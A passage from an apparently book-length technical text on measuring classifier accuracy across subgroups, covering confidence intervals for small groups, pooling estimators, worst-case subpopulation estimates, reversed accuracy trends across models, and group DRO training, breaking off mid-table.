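Fifty cases give only a rough estimate of accuracy on one group, and the problem is bigger when an evaluator tests many groups and reports the lowest result. Suppose a test set has 20 groups of 50 cases, and the classifier's true accuracy, meaning its accuracy over an unlimited supply of similar cases, is 95% on every group. Each group has 2.5 errors on average, but the number varies by chance. The worst group typically has six errors, so it scores 88%, and there is a 21% chance that it scores 86% or less. An evaluator who reported 88% as the worst-group accuracy would wrongly imply that the classifier is weaker on that group than on the others.

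### Errors in both directions

The lowest measured accuracy can never be higher than the measured accuracy of the group that is truly worst. That group's measured accuracy is right on average, so the lowest figure is, on average, too low. The bias grows with the number of groups and shrinks with the number of cases in each. If true accuracy is 95% everywhere, these are the average values of the lowest measured accuracy:

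| Number of groups | 50 cases each | 500 cases each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 91.3% | 93.8% |
| 20 | 88.6% | 93.1% |
| 100 | 85.9% | 92.4% |

Two worst-group figures are comparable only if they cover the same groups with similar sample sizes. Otherwise, a developer who checks 100 groups will look worse than one who checks five.

Small samples can also hide a weakness. A classifier that makes no mistakes on 50 cases may still have an error rate near 6%, because at a true rate of 5.8% it would get all 50 right 5% of the time. For n cases with no mistakes, this upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. In the 20-group example, there is an 80% chance that at least one group gets a perfect score, even though the classifier's true error rate is about 5% in every group. A group with a true accuracy of 85% would score 90% or better on 50 cases about 22% of the time.

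### An interval for each group

The first remedy is to give a confidence interval with every group's accuracy. The usual textbook interval, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), has zero width when the measured accuracy p is 100%, which is absurd for 50 cases. The Wilson interval avoids this. It contains every true accuracy that lies within z standard errors of the measured one, where the standard error depends on the true accuracy, not the measured one. Its limits are

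(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 44 correct answers out of 50, the interval runs from 76.2% to 94.4%. For 50 out of 50, it runs from 92.9% to 100%. That allows an error rate of up to 7.1%, more than the 5.8% above, because a two-sided interval permits only a 2.5% chance of error on each side.

*meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) is free software for medical imaging that calculates Wilson intervals for accuracy and recall in every group. The user sets the minimum group size and the maximum number of attributes that can be combined to define a group.

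### Allowing for the number of groups

The interval for 44 correct out of 50 has an upper limit of 94.4%, just below the true accuracy of 95%. This happens often with the worst of many groups. With 20 groups, there is a 54% chance that at least one interval lies entirely below the true accuracy.

The Bonferroni correction, described earlier for automated searches, also works for intervals. For 20 groups, the evaluator divides the 5% error allowance by 20 and calculates 99.75% intervals, using z = 3.02. The interval for 44 out of 50 then runs from 68.1% to 96.2%. With at least 95% confidence, all 20 intervals contain their groups' true accuracies, even if some groups share examples. The range from the lowest of the 20 lower limits to the lowest of the 20 upper limits is therefore a valid, though wide, 95% confidence interval for the true worst-group accuracy.

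Sutariya and Petersen test for differences between groups using the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which finds more real differences than plain Bonferroni. Each test gives a p-value, the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups were equally accurate. With 20 tests, the smallest p-value has to be below 5%/20, the next smallest below 5%/19, and so on until one fails.

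They compare each group with the people who differ from it on every attribute, such as women under 25 with men of 25 and over. This keeps the number of tests down, but it can miss the kind of failure that crossing attributes should reveal. In the earlier example, where accuracy was 80% for younger women and for older men and 100% for everyone else, the software would compare the two weak groups with each other and find no difference. Comparing each group with everyone outside it, or with the accuracy the application requires, would avoid this.

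A significant difference also doesn't show why groups differ. In Sutariya and Petersen's skin-lesion example, accuracy differed significantly between groups but AUC didn't. They attribute the accuracy gaps mainly to differences in how common malignant lesions were in each group.

### How many cases a group needs

To estimate an accuracy of about a to within d either way, with 95% confidence, a group needs about

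n = 1.96² × a × (1 − a) / d²

cases. For an accuracy near 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points, that is 138, or about 140 in round numbers. A margin of 2 points takes about 860 cases. Keeping the margin at 5 points with the correction for 20 groups takes about 330 in each group. To show that an error rate is below 1%, the classifier has to get about 300 cases in a row right.

If a group makes up 1% of patients, an evaluator who samples at random needs 14,000 patients to get 140 from that group. It is usually cheaper to collect extra cases from rare groups and give them less weight when calculating overall accuracy. Recall is calculated only on ill patients, so a group where 5% are ill needs 2,800 members to supply 140. Several scans of one patient provide less information than the same number from different patients. With five scans per patient and a correlation of 0.5 between errors on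 the same patient's scans, 140 scans provide about as much information as 47 independent ones.

Extra cases help only if the evaluator draws them at random within the group, or knows how the sampling departed from random. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, demonstrate this with PRISM, a collection of conversations in which users rated language models' answers. They made answers that users had rejected about twice as likely to be sampled as the others, much as a company might choose cases to review based on complaints. The bias in the estimates persisted as the sample grew, so the intervals narrowed around the wrong values.

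### Pooling related groups

Some groups will never have 140 cases. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a test set of 5,000 patients with diabetes. Of the 2,689 women in it, 620 are over 80, and only six of those are Hispanic. Eight of the 32 combinations of sex, age band and ethnicity have fewer than ten patients.

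Their method treats each group's measured accuracy as a noisy observation and fits a regression to all the groups at once. The regression predicts accuracy from sex, age and ethnicity, from clinical averages such as the number of earlier hospital stays, and from a separate term for each full combination of attributes. The fit minimises

sum over groups of (predicted − measured)² / sampling variance + λ × (sum of the absolute coefficients)

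If λ is zero, the separate terms make each group's estimate equal to its measured accuracy. If λ is very large, all the coefficients become zero and every group gets the same estimate. Cross-validation picks a value in between. The estimate for the six Hispanic women over 80 then draws on results for other women, other people over 80 and other Hispanic patients.

Herlihy and colleagues treated 73,988 hospital admissions as the whole population, repeatedly drew test sets of 5,000 from it, and compared the estimates of accuracy and five other measures with the true figures. Pooling gave much smaller errors than measuring each group separately, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. Two simpler methods that pull every group's estimate towards a common average did about as well. Pooling narrowed the confidence intervals by at most 20%, which would otherwise take about 56% more cases, so an estimate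 for a group of six patients remains very uncertain. For one measure, the share of readmissions that the model missed, Herlihy and colleagues detected no variation between groups. Because the intervals were so wide, they conclude that the samples were too small, not that the model served all groups equally well.

A standard model that Kawano and colleagues build on shows how much pooling to expect:

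estimate = γ × measured accuracy + (1 − γ) × predicted accuracy, where γ = σ² / (σ² + d)

Here d is the variance that sampling adds to the measured accuracy, and σ² is the variance of the groups' true accuracies around the predictions. In groups of 50 with an accuracy of 95%, sampling alone produces a standard deviation of 3.1 percentage points. If the true accuracies have a standard deviation of 3 points, γ is 0.49, and a measured 88% becomes 91.6% when the prediction is 95%. If they have a standard deviation of only 1 point, the same 88% becomes 94.3%.

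Kawano and colleagues tested a fuller version on Microsoft's language model phi-4. They had its results on all 9,324 questions of a benchmark with 34 task types, but gave the method only a tenth of them, about 27 per type. The typical error was 8.2 percentage points when they measured each type separately and 5.9 with their full method. Pulling the estimates for the types towards a common average contributed little on its own. Most of the gain came from records of how many earlier models had answered each question correctly. With these records, the method could correct for a sample of unusually easy questions and predict which task types would be hard.

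Such side information can also increase the typical error, which rose to about 10.5 points when the only extra information was whether one weak earlier model had answered correctly and the method took that information at face value. A version that estimated how far to trust the information avoided this increase. On PRISM, in the quarter of groups with the least precise estimates, the pooled intervals averaged 7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 15 points when each group was measured separately. *SureMap* (2024) also tunes the amount of pooling across intersecting groups, and reports further gains from adding results on even one other task.

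Pooling can seriously distort worst-case figures, because a small group that is truly much worse than the others can look like noise. Suppose a classifier's true accuracy on some group is 50%, and it gets three of the group's six test cases right. With the 3-point standard deviation above, the pooled estimate is about 90%. Simulations can hide this problem. In a simulation from *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026), a study of estimates from school tests, a method that pulled groups strongly towards the average did well for groups of three students or fewer, largely because the simulation had placed their true scores near that average.

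The lowest pooled estimate tends to be too high, while the lowest measured accuracy tends to be too low. If a test set has 20 groups of 50 examples each, and the groups' true accuracies average 95% with a standard deviation of 3 points, the lowest measured accuracy would average about 87%, the lowest true accuracy about 89% and the lowest pooled estimate about 91%. It makes sense to report the measured and pooled figures together.

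### Testing the worst group again

The most direct check is to test new cases from the lowest-scoring group, as with a weak group found by a search. If the 88% group from the opening example has a true accuracy of 95%, there is about a 1% chance that it will score 90% or less on 140 new cases. This also takes far fewer cases than collecting 140 for each of the 20 groups. *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026) proves that new data also give an unbiased estimate in a different problem, measuring how much bias remains after a correction.

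The retested group may not be the true worst one, though, so on average the new figure overestimates worst-group accuracy. Retesting the three or four lowest groups reduces this problem.

### The worst share of cases, by their features

All these methods need a list of groups. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, revised December 2025) estimates the worst case without one. The evaluator chooses features Z, such as age, hospital and scanner settings, and a minimum share α of the population. The method then searches for the worst-performing subset that contains at least that share and whose membership depends only on Z.

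Write μ(Z) for the expected loss among all cases with the same value of Z. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, μ(Z) is their error rate. The worst-case loss W is the average of μ(Z) over the share α of cases where it is highest. An equivalent formula, which is easier to compute, is

W = minimum over η of [ η + (1/α) × average of max(μ(Z) − η, 0) ]

The minimum occurs when η is the cutoff that separates the worst share α from the rest. The 96% accurate classifier in the earlier example had an error rate of 30% on a tenth of the data, identified by one measurement, and 1.1% on the rest. If Z is that measurement, W is 30% for α = 10% and about 15.6% for α = 20%, because half of the worst fifth then comes from the data with the 1.1% error rate.

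An evaluator never observes μ(Z), only whether the classifier got each case right, so the method has to estimate it:

1. Divide the test data into K folds and set one aside.
2. On the other folds, train a regression to predict each case's loss from Z, and find the cutoff above which the worst share α of the predictions lies.
3. On the fold set aside, average the highest share α of the predicted losses.
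4. Correct this average. For every case in the fold whose prediction is above the cutoff, take the actual loss minus the predicted loss. Add these differences up and divide by α times the number of cases in the fold.
5. Repeat with each fold set aside in turn, and average the K results.

Suppose the regression predicts an average error rate of 25% in the worst tenth, but the classifier is wrong on 31% of those cases in the held-out fold. The correction adds 6 points, so the estimate is 31%. The evaluator fits the regression on some of the data to choose a subset with high predicted loss, then measures the loss in that subset on the rest of the data, just as one would retest a worst group. A poor regression will tend to pick a subset that isn't the worst, which makes the classifier look safer than it is.

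Li, Namkoong and Xia prove that as the number of test cases n grows, the estimate's error becomes normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation proportional to 1/√n. This gives an ordinary 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The regression's error may shrink more slowly than the estimate's, but it must shrink faster than n^(−1/3). The proof also assumes that μ(Z) varies smoothly around the cutoff, which fails if Z takes only a few values. In that case, Wilson intervals for the separate groups work better. They also prove bounds on the error for a finite sample, which grow in proportion to 1/α, so very small shares need much more data.

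If choosing α is difficult, the evaluator can set a maximum acceptable loss and find the smallest share of cases at which W does not exceed it. In the same example, a maximum error rate of 10% gives a share of about 32%. Every subset defined by Z that holds at least 32% of the cases meets the limit, but smaller ones may not.

In one experiment, Li, Namkoong and Xia used data on 4,788 patients to compare four ways of predicting the dose of warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose can differ tenfold between patients. They used every recorded feature as Z. Linear regression did about as well as the more complex models at every α, which is a good reason to prefer it. But on the worst 5% of patients, the loss was up to six times the average for all patients.

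Another experiment used satellite images with 62 categories of land use. Four models had similar accuracy on images from 2013 or earlier. The one with the lowest average loss was DenseNet IRM, whose training penalises cues that work differently in different places or periods. The worst-case estimates instead favoured CLIP WiSE-FT, a model that had first learned from 400 million pairs of images and text. Images from 2016 to 2018 then served as a check:

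| Model | Loss, older images | Accuracy, older images | Accuracy, later images | Accuracy, later images of Africa | Loss, later images of Africa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 2.78 | 61% | 56% | 38% | 3.08 |
| DenseNet, ordinary training | 2.78 | 61% | 53% | 33% | 5.41 |
| DenseNet IRM | 2.44 | 59% | 51% | 31% | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 2.75 | 61% | 53% | 31% | 5.61 |

Using the worst-case estimate would have selected the model that held up best, without any later images. This evidence is encouraging but limited, since it is one correct choice among four models. The advantage is also larger in loss than in accuracy. The loss penalises confident errors heavily, so part of the gap may come from CLIP WiSE-FT making its errors with lower confidence.

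The result depends heavily on the features in Z. Adding a feature cannot lower the true worst-case loss, and may raise it, because it allows more subsets. In the satellite experiment, adding the true category to the location, date and weather data made the worst-case loss of every model much higher. If Z includes everything about a case, including its label, the method can pick out individual errors, and the figure is again the unrestricted worst case. If Z omits the feature that matters, the method averages the failures with other cases. For example, a model that fails on patients with a certain implant will look fine if Z contains only age and sex, unless the implant is more common at certain ages. Any report should therefore state the features and the share α next to the figure, and the evaluator should choose them before seeing results.

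### Choosing settings on a handful of cases

Developers also use small groups to choose between versions of a model. This introduces the opposite bias, because they pick the version with the highest score. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested methods that stop image classifiers from relying on misleading cues. They deliberately kept the data scarce. Most of their datasets had 800 training and 200 validation images, and the smallest groups had eight images in training and two in validation.

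Accuracy on a group of two images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Even if the classifier gets both right, the Wilson interval runs from 34% to 100%. Delzer and Bender chose settings by the average of four groups' accuracies, so one more correct answer in a group of two raised the score by 12.5 percentage points. Testing many versions also makes it more likely that some will score well by luck. If 50 versions each had a true accuracy of 40% on the group, we would expect about eight to get both images right.

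One of the methods, P-ClArC, removes the misleading cue from the network's internal calculations at a layer that the developer chooses. On a version of the CelebA blond-hair task with even fewer blond men, validation accuracy was highest at layer 1, but test accuracy was highest at layer 6. Delzer and Bender therefore chose a worse model than the best one available, and validation overstated its accuracy. On microscope images of ovarian follicles, their procedure chose a version with a test accuracy of 76.6%, although changing one setting would have given 81.1%.

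On simple artificial images of squares, validation exaggerated accuracy but still identified the best layer. Errors in the group labels made validation less reliable. When an automatic method supplied the labels for the follicle images, validation results for another method, RR-ClArC, were not usefully related to its test results. The version selected by validation scored 68.8%, below the uncorrected model's 72.5%. Choosing by loss instead of accuracy made no substantial difference in preliminary comparisons.

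Cross-validation would use all ten minority images in the estimate instead of two. Even so, eight correct out of ten gives a confidence interval from 49% to 94%, so the developer needs more minority images to detect small differences between settings.

### Kinds of case that the test data barely cover

Some kinds of case may have no test examples. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) proposes estimating what share of cases in deployment belong to such thinly covered kinds. It divides cases into states, such as combinations of activity, sensor position and intensity of movement for a fitness tracker. The blind-spot mass B(τ) is the total probability, in deployment, of all states that have fewer than τ examples in the data.

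For τ = 1, this is the probability that the next case belongs to a state nobody has seen. The Good–Turing estimate, which dates from 1953, is

B(1) ≈ f₁ / n

where f₁ is the number of states that appear exactly once among n cases. The idea is that a case from such a state would have been new if it had come last. If 80 of 1,000 test cases are the only ones of their kind, about 8% of future cases will be of kinds missing from the test set. Applying the same reasoning to higher counts gives the share of test cases whose state appears τ times or fewer.

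Overall accuracy in deployment is again an average weighted by size, with weight B on the thinly covered states and 1 − B on the rest. If B is 20% and accuracy on the rest is 97%, overall accuracy could be anywhere from 77.6% to 97.6%, depending on accuracy on the thinly covered states. To reach 95% overall, the classifier would need 87% accuracy on those states.

Blind-spot mass, the share of probability in states with fewer than five examples, depends on how finely the states are divided. In one set of motion data, dividing 14 activities by sensor tilt and movement intensity produced 78 states and raised the blind-spot mass. Pal and colleagues used even finer divisions when they compared a different set, from a wrist-worn sensor, with 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code. They report a blind-spot mass of about 95% for both and take the agreement as evidence of a general property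 of machine-learning systems. The agreement is weak evidence, because with fine enough divisions every case is unique and the figure is 100% for any dataset.

They also calculated these results from each state's observed share of the data, not from the Good–Turing formula. The observed share of an unseen state is zero, so this method would always put B(1) at zero and tends to underestimate the mass at higher thresholds. The Good–Turing formula needs independent cases drawn from the deployment mix. Overlapping recordings of the same few people don't meet this condition, and they make states look better covered than they are.

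A classifier may still be accurate when blind-spot mass is high, since it may handle an unfamiliar combination well if it has learned the parts separately. Blind-spot mass is most useful for deciding where to collect test cases, when experts have defined the states in advance and the threshold suits the purpose. Five examples are very few for measuring accuracy, because even if the classifier gets all five right, the Wilson interval starts at 57%.

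## How worst-case figures change the choice between models

A developer with several finished models usually picks the one with the highest overall accuracy. That is safe if the same model is also the most accurate on the hardest cases. On the breast cancer data, eight classifiers ranked differently on a hard split, but their results differed by only a few cases. Studies with thousands of models give better evidence of when the ranking changes and whether choosing or training models for their worst group helps.

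### Accuracy on the line

When researchers test many models on familiar data and on data from a new source, such as another hospital, the models that do better on one usually do better on the other. Researchers call this pattern accuracy-on-the-line because the models lie near a straight line on a plot of the two accuracies (after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%). Many have taken it as a sign that spurious correlations (misleading cues such as the coloured patches beside benign skin lesions) do little harm in practice.

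Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that the pattern often comes from mixing different kinds of case. Their procedure, OODSelect, searches the new data for a subset on which the line slopes the other way:

1. Train many different models on the same data. Salaudeen and colleagues trained between 710 and 4,200 per dataset, with different architectures, starting points and settings.
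2. Measure each model's accuracy on held-out cases from the training sources.
3. For every case from the new source, record which models label it correctly.
4. Fix a subset size S, and look for the S cases on which the models' accuracy has the lowest correlation with their accuracy in step 2.

There are far too many subsets to try them all. The search therefore gives each case a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually to minimise

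correlation + λ × (S − sum of the weights)²

where the second term keeps the total weight close to S. Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of the models to choose the cases and 20% to tune the search. They calculated the final correlations on the remaining 20%.

For each dataset, the table shows the largest subset found with a rank correlation of −0.3 or lower. Rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models can't dominate it.

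| New data | Cases | Correlation, all cases | Reversed subset | Correlation there | Rank correlation there |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| Everyday photographs | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
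| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife photographs | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | +0.35 |

A plot in the paper gives slightly different figures for the X-rays, 0.86 for all the images and −0.60 for the 55,000. The reversal can be almost perfect on smaller subsets, with a correlation of −0.99 on 30,000 X-rays. On 1,000 wildlife photographs the correlation is −0.77, but the rank correlation is only −0.22. For the sketches and the slides from hospital 5, the rank correlation is positive, so a few unusual models probably account for the reversal. The X-rays and the comments provide much stronger evidence of a reversal.

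Several controls support the X-ray result. Random subsets of 55,000 images kept a correlation of 0.84. So did the 55,000 images that the largest number of models got wrong, which suggests that difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal. The reversal also appeared, more weakly, when the held-out models came from different architecture families than the models used to choose the images. Choosing the images least like the training data usually gave positive correlations.

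The difficulty control is less convincing elsewhere. For subsets of up to 1,000 X-rays, its correlation is exactly zero, presumably because every model misclassifies all of those images. On the slides from hospital 5, the 2,500 most-misclassified cases have a rank correlation of −0.74, while the 2,500 selected by OODSelect have a rank correlation of +0.26. Wrong labels could produce such a negative correlation, since better models disagree with wrong labels more often.

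General-purpose models that match images with text, and that weren't trained specifically on these datasets, showed no reversal, with a correlation of 0.94 on the selected X-rays. This fits the idea that the reversal depends on cues learned from the training hospitals. It doesn't show that these models are free of spurious correlations, because both sets of images were new to them (or both were familiar, if the public datasets were in their training data).

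### What "up to 75% of new data" means

In MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The 6% and 75% match the smallest and largest reversed subsets in the paper, which rounds the X-ray share down from 77%. But a correlation of −0.3 means only that models that are better on average tend to do somewhat worse on a subset, so the best average model isn't necessarily the worst there.

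The percentage also includes many cases on which the choice of model makes no difference. Suppose model A labels 800 of 1,000 new X-rays correctly and model B labels 750 correctly. Both are right on 680, only A on 120, only B on 70, and neither on 130. If we remove 51 of the X-rays that only A gets right, A is right on 749 of the remaining 949 and B on 750. A is therefore less accurate than B on a subset containing 95% of the data, although B is right and A is wrong on only 70 X-rays.

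OODSelect's result is harder to produce than this, because one subset has to reverse the trend among about 360 X-ray models that weren't used to choose it. But the subset can contain neutral cases in the same way. The X-ray result means roughly that the better models' whole advantage at the new hospital comes from the other 16,433 images. On the 55,000 images in the subset, models with higher accuracy at the training hospitals did no better on average, and probably slightly worse. The correlation doesn't measure how much worse, since even −0.99 could go with a drop of one percentage point.

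A hospital also has no rule for telling which of its patients belong to the 55,000. The search chose them by the models' right and wrong answers, and Salaudeen and colleagues tested the selection on held-out models but not on held-out images. Recorded attributes help only a little in identifying these cases. The label "no finding" applies to 39% of the subset and 38% of all the images, and "pleural other" applies to 68% and 61%. In the conference version, Salaudeen and colleagues write more cautiously that the usual positive correlation "can be" an artifact of mixing cases. OODSelect is good evidence that a ranking by overall accuracy can fail on a large part of the data, but a developer choosing between two particular models still needs to compare them on groups defined by a rule.

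### When a second source lowers the worst figure

Adding training data from another hospital, which developers often do to make a model more reliable, can create a spurious correlation that neither hospital's data contained. In two of the X-ray collections studied in *When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), fluid around the lungs appears in 40.3% of one hospital's images and 6.0% of the other's. A model trained on the combined data can lower its loss by recognising the hospital, even though this doesn't help it tell which patients within a hospital are ill.

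For each of nine labels, Compton and colleagues trained models on images from one of four hospitals, then on images from that hospital plus a second. They tested both versions on both hospitals and took the lowest accuracy among four groups, the ill and healthy patients of each hospital. Adding the second hospital lowered this worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 settings (43%), even though half of the groups came from that hospital. When they kept the total number of training images the same, adding the second hospital lowered it in 51% of settings.

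In 37 of the 47 settings, accuracy rose on the patients whom a guess based on the hospital would get right and fell on the others, which is strong evidence that the models used the hospital as a cue. Some of the drops may have a simpler cause, because a model trained on fewer ill patients tends to label fewer people ill, and the drops were more common when the added hospital had a lower share of ill patients.

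Adding data from a second hospital almost always helped with enlarged hearts, which are relatively easy to recognise, but usually hurt with pneumonia. Removing cases until both hospitals had the same share of ill patients often helped, but in some settings it left worst-group accuracy lower than training on one hospital alone. Developers can't easily predict which sources will help. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026), a study of intensive-care data, found no significant correlation between an added source's similarity to the test data and its effect on subgroup accuracy. Developers therefore have to train with and without the new source and compare the accuracy for each group.

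### Training for the worst group

Because ordinary training neglects small groups by minimising the average loss, an obvious alternative is to minimise the loss of the worst group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed the standard version for neural networks, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). It looks for the parameters θ that achieve

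min over θ of (max over groups g of the average loss on g)

This method trains against the worst mix of groups, as Hu and colleagues did, but doesn't limit how far the mix may shift, so the worst mix consists entirely of the worst group. Every training case needs a group label, but the finished model doesn't use one.

Training only on whichever group is currently worst can be unstable. Sagawa and colleagues instead give each group a weight q_g, starting with equal weights, and repeat three steps:

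1. Pick a group g at random, pick a training case from it, and calculate the loss.
2. Multiply q_g by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Adjust θ to lower the loss on that case, with a step proportional to q_g.

Suppose two groups have losses of 2.0 and 0.2, and η is 0.1. If the losses stayed the same, the first group's weight would grow from 50% to 86% after each group had come up ten times. In practice the model improves on the first group, so the losses move closer together and the weight grows more slowly. The procedure takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

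With the usual settings, it did little for two of the three datasets that Sagawa and colleagues tried. Large networks can label nearly every training case correctly, in every group. Each group's training loss is then close to zero, which leaves no worst group to improve, and the failures appear only on new cases. Group DRO therefore needs strong regularisation, meaning something that stops the model from fitting the training data perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues used a penalty on large parameters, or stopped training early. These are the worst-group accuracies on test data, in per cent, for ordinary training and then group DRO:

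| Dataset | Usual settings | Strong penalty | Early stopping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 60.0 / 76.9 | 21.3 / 84.6 | 6.7 / 86.0 |
| CelebA, blond hair | 41.1 / 41.1 | 37.8 / 86.7 | 25.0 / 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.7 / 66.4 | – | 66.0 / 77.7 |

(MultiNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Words like "never" are a misleading cue for contradiction. The strong penalty did not help there.)

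On the two image datasets, regularisation lowered accuracy on the weakest group under ordinary training, because a model that can't fit every case gets the rare ones wrong first. Group DRO prevents this by minimising the loss on the worst group.

Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. On Waterbirds, the drop was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Developers can make training focus more on small groups by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of cases in the group and C is a constant they tune. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered overall accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

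### What it costs in overall accuracy

Sagawa and colleagues also tuned each method separately and compared group DRO with a simpler remedy, drawing training cases equally often from every group:

| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | Overall | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% |
| | Worst group | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | Overall | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
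| | Worst group | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | Overall | 82.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% |
| | Worst group | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Sampling groups equally gets most of the benefit of group DRO on the two image datasets. It fails on MultiNLI because groups with equal weight can still differ in difficulty, whereas group DRO gives more weight to groups with higher losses.

Group DRO lowers overall accuracy on CelebA by 2 points, which means about 200 more errors in 10,000 photographs with the training mix. About 85 of those photographs show blond men. If blond men are the worst group for both models, group DRO makes about 35 fewer mistakes on them and about 235 more on everyone else. The two models would be equally accurate overall if blond men made up about 5.5% of the photographs, and group DRO would be more accurate if their share were higher.

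### Waterbirds without group labels

Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto land or water backgrounds. Of the 4,795 training images, 3,498 show land birds on land and 1,057 show water birds on water. Only 184 show land birds on water, and 56 show water birds on land. In the test set, half the birds of each kind are on the background that is rare for them in training, so a model that relies on the background does badly.

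Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, tested a simple way to do without group labels. The idea is that a trained network labels typical images by a shared rule but memorises the exceptions, and that memorised answers are fragile. Kumar blurred every training image and flagged those for which the model's answer changed. This caught 70% of the images with the wrong background and 3.5% to 7.3% of the others. Kumar then retrained the model, sampling equally from flagged and unflagged images of each class. For comparison, another model used the true groups:

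| | Ordinary | Detected cases | True group labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Land birds on land | 99.7% | 97.8% | 96.8% |
| Land birds on water | 77.8% | 81.0% | 89.7% |
| Water birds on land | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% |
| Water birds on water | 93.6% | 93.5% | 91.9% |
| Overall, test mix | 85.8% | 88.9% | 92.3% |
| Overall, training mix | 97.0% | 96.0% | 95.3% |

Upweighting the 462 flagged images improved worst-group accuracy 82% as much as using the true labels did, although only 169 of them had the wrong background. Upweighting a typical image by mistake does little harm.

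The last row weights Kumar's group accuracies by each group's share of the training data, which reverses the order of the three models. Rebalancing raises overall accuracy on the test set, where half the birds are on the wrong background, but would lower it on data where only 5% are. A claim that training for the worst group does not lower overall accuracy may therefore hold only because the test set is balanced.

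Kumar's result comes from one dataset and one training run. Blurring may also work unusually well on Waterbirds, because it removes the fine detail of the bird but leaves the background recognisable. If the misleading cue were a small mark on an X-ray, blurring might remove the cue and so flag the wrong images.

### Results across many methods

The largest comparison is by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, who trained over 10,000 models using 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical data. When no group labels were available for training or validation, ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 59.9%, averaged over the datasets. These are the averages for some of the alternatives:

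| Method | Average worst-group accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Retraining only the final layer on balanced data (DFR) | 66.2% |
| Group DRO, with classes as the groups | 64.5% |
| Sampling equally from each class | 64.3% |
| Ordinary training | 59.9% |
| Training on the worst share of single cases (CVaR) | 57.8% |
| Learning from Failure | 52.9% |

The best method gains about six points on average, but the gains vary widely between datasets. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose from 41.7% to 75.8%. On MultiNLI, no method improved on ordinary training by more than 0.4 points. Training on the share of individual cases that the model handles worst did worse than ordinary training, as one might expect, since this method ignores which group a case belongs to.

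Yang and colleagues found that the effect of rebalancing the final layer depended on the cause of the weakness. It raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points where the data contained a spurious correlation and by 11.9 where one class was rare. It made no difference where some kinds of case were uncommon, and slightly lowered accuracy where they were missing from the training data. Rebalancing only changes the weights on features the network has already learned, so it can't add features that weren't needed in training.

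In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) correct a model's final layer only in the directions where its doubtful cases concentrate. Without group labels, their method had higher worst-group accuracy than any of 24 alternatives on five of seven datasets. It beat ordinary training by 6.1 points on intensive-care records but by only 0.9 on a registry of heart patients, where several established methods did worse than ordinary training.

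They also prove that using an incomplete list of groups is risky. Any population made up of several groups has at least one group whose omission from group DRO means that either ordinary training was already optimal for the remaining groups, or some solution that is optimal for them does worse on the omitted group than ordinary training. Not every omission does harm, but high worst-group accuracy on the listed groups guarantees nothing about the others. Developers should therefore keep some groups out of training and use them only for evaluation.

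### Choosing by the worst group or the worst class

Methods that don't use group labels in training often use them later to select the final model. For example, *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) used worst-group accuracy to select the final version of every method it compared. Such results overstate what a developer without group labels could achieve.

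Yang and colleagues measured how much that developer would lose. They tracked many models through training and used different rules to decide when to stop, then compared the results with the stopping point that gave the best worst-group accuracy. The table shows the average loss on six datasets and the results for two of them:

| Rule for choosing on validation data | CelebA | CheXpert | Average of six |
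| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest worst-class accuracy | −5.0 | −0.4 | −1.8 |
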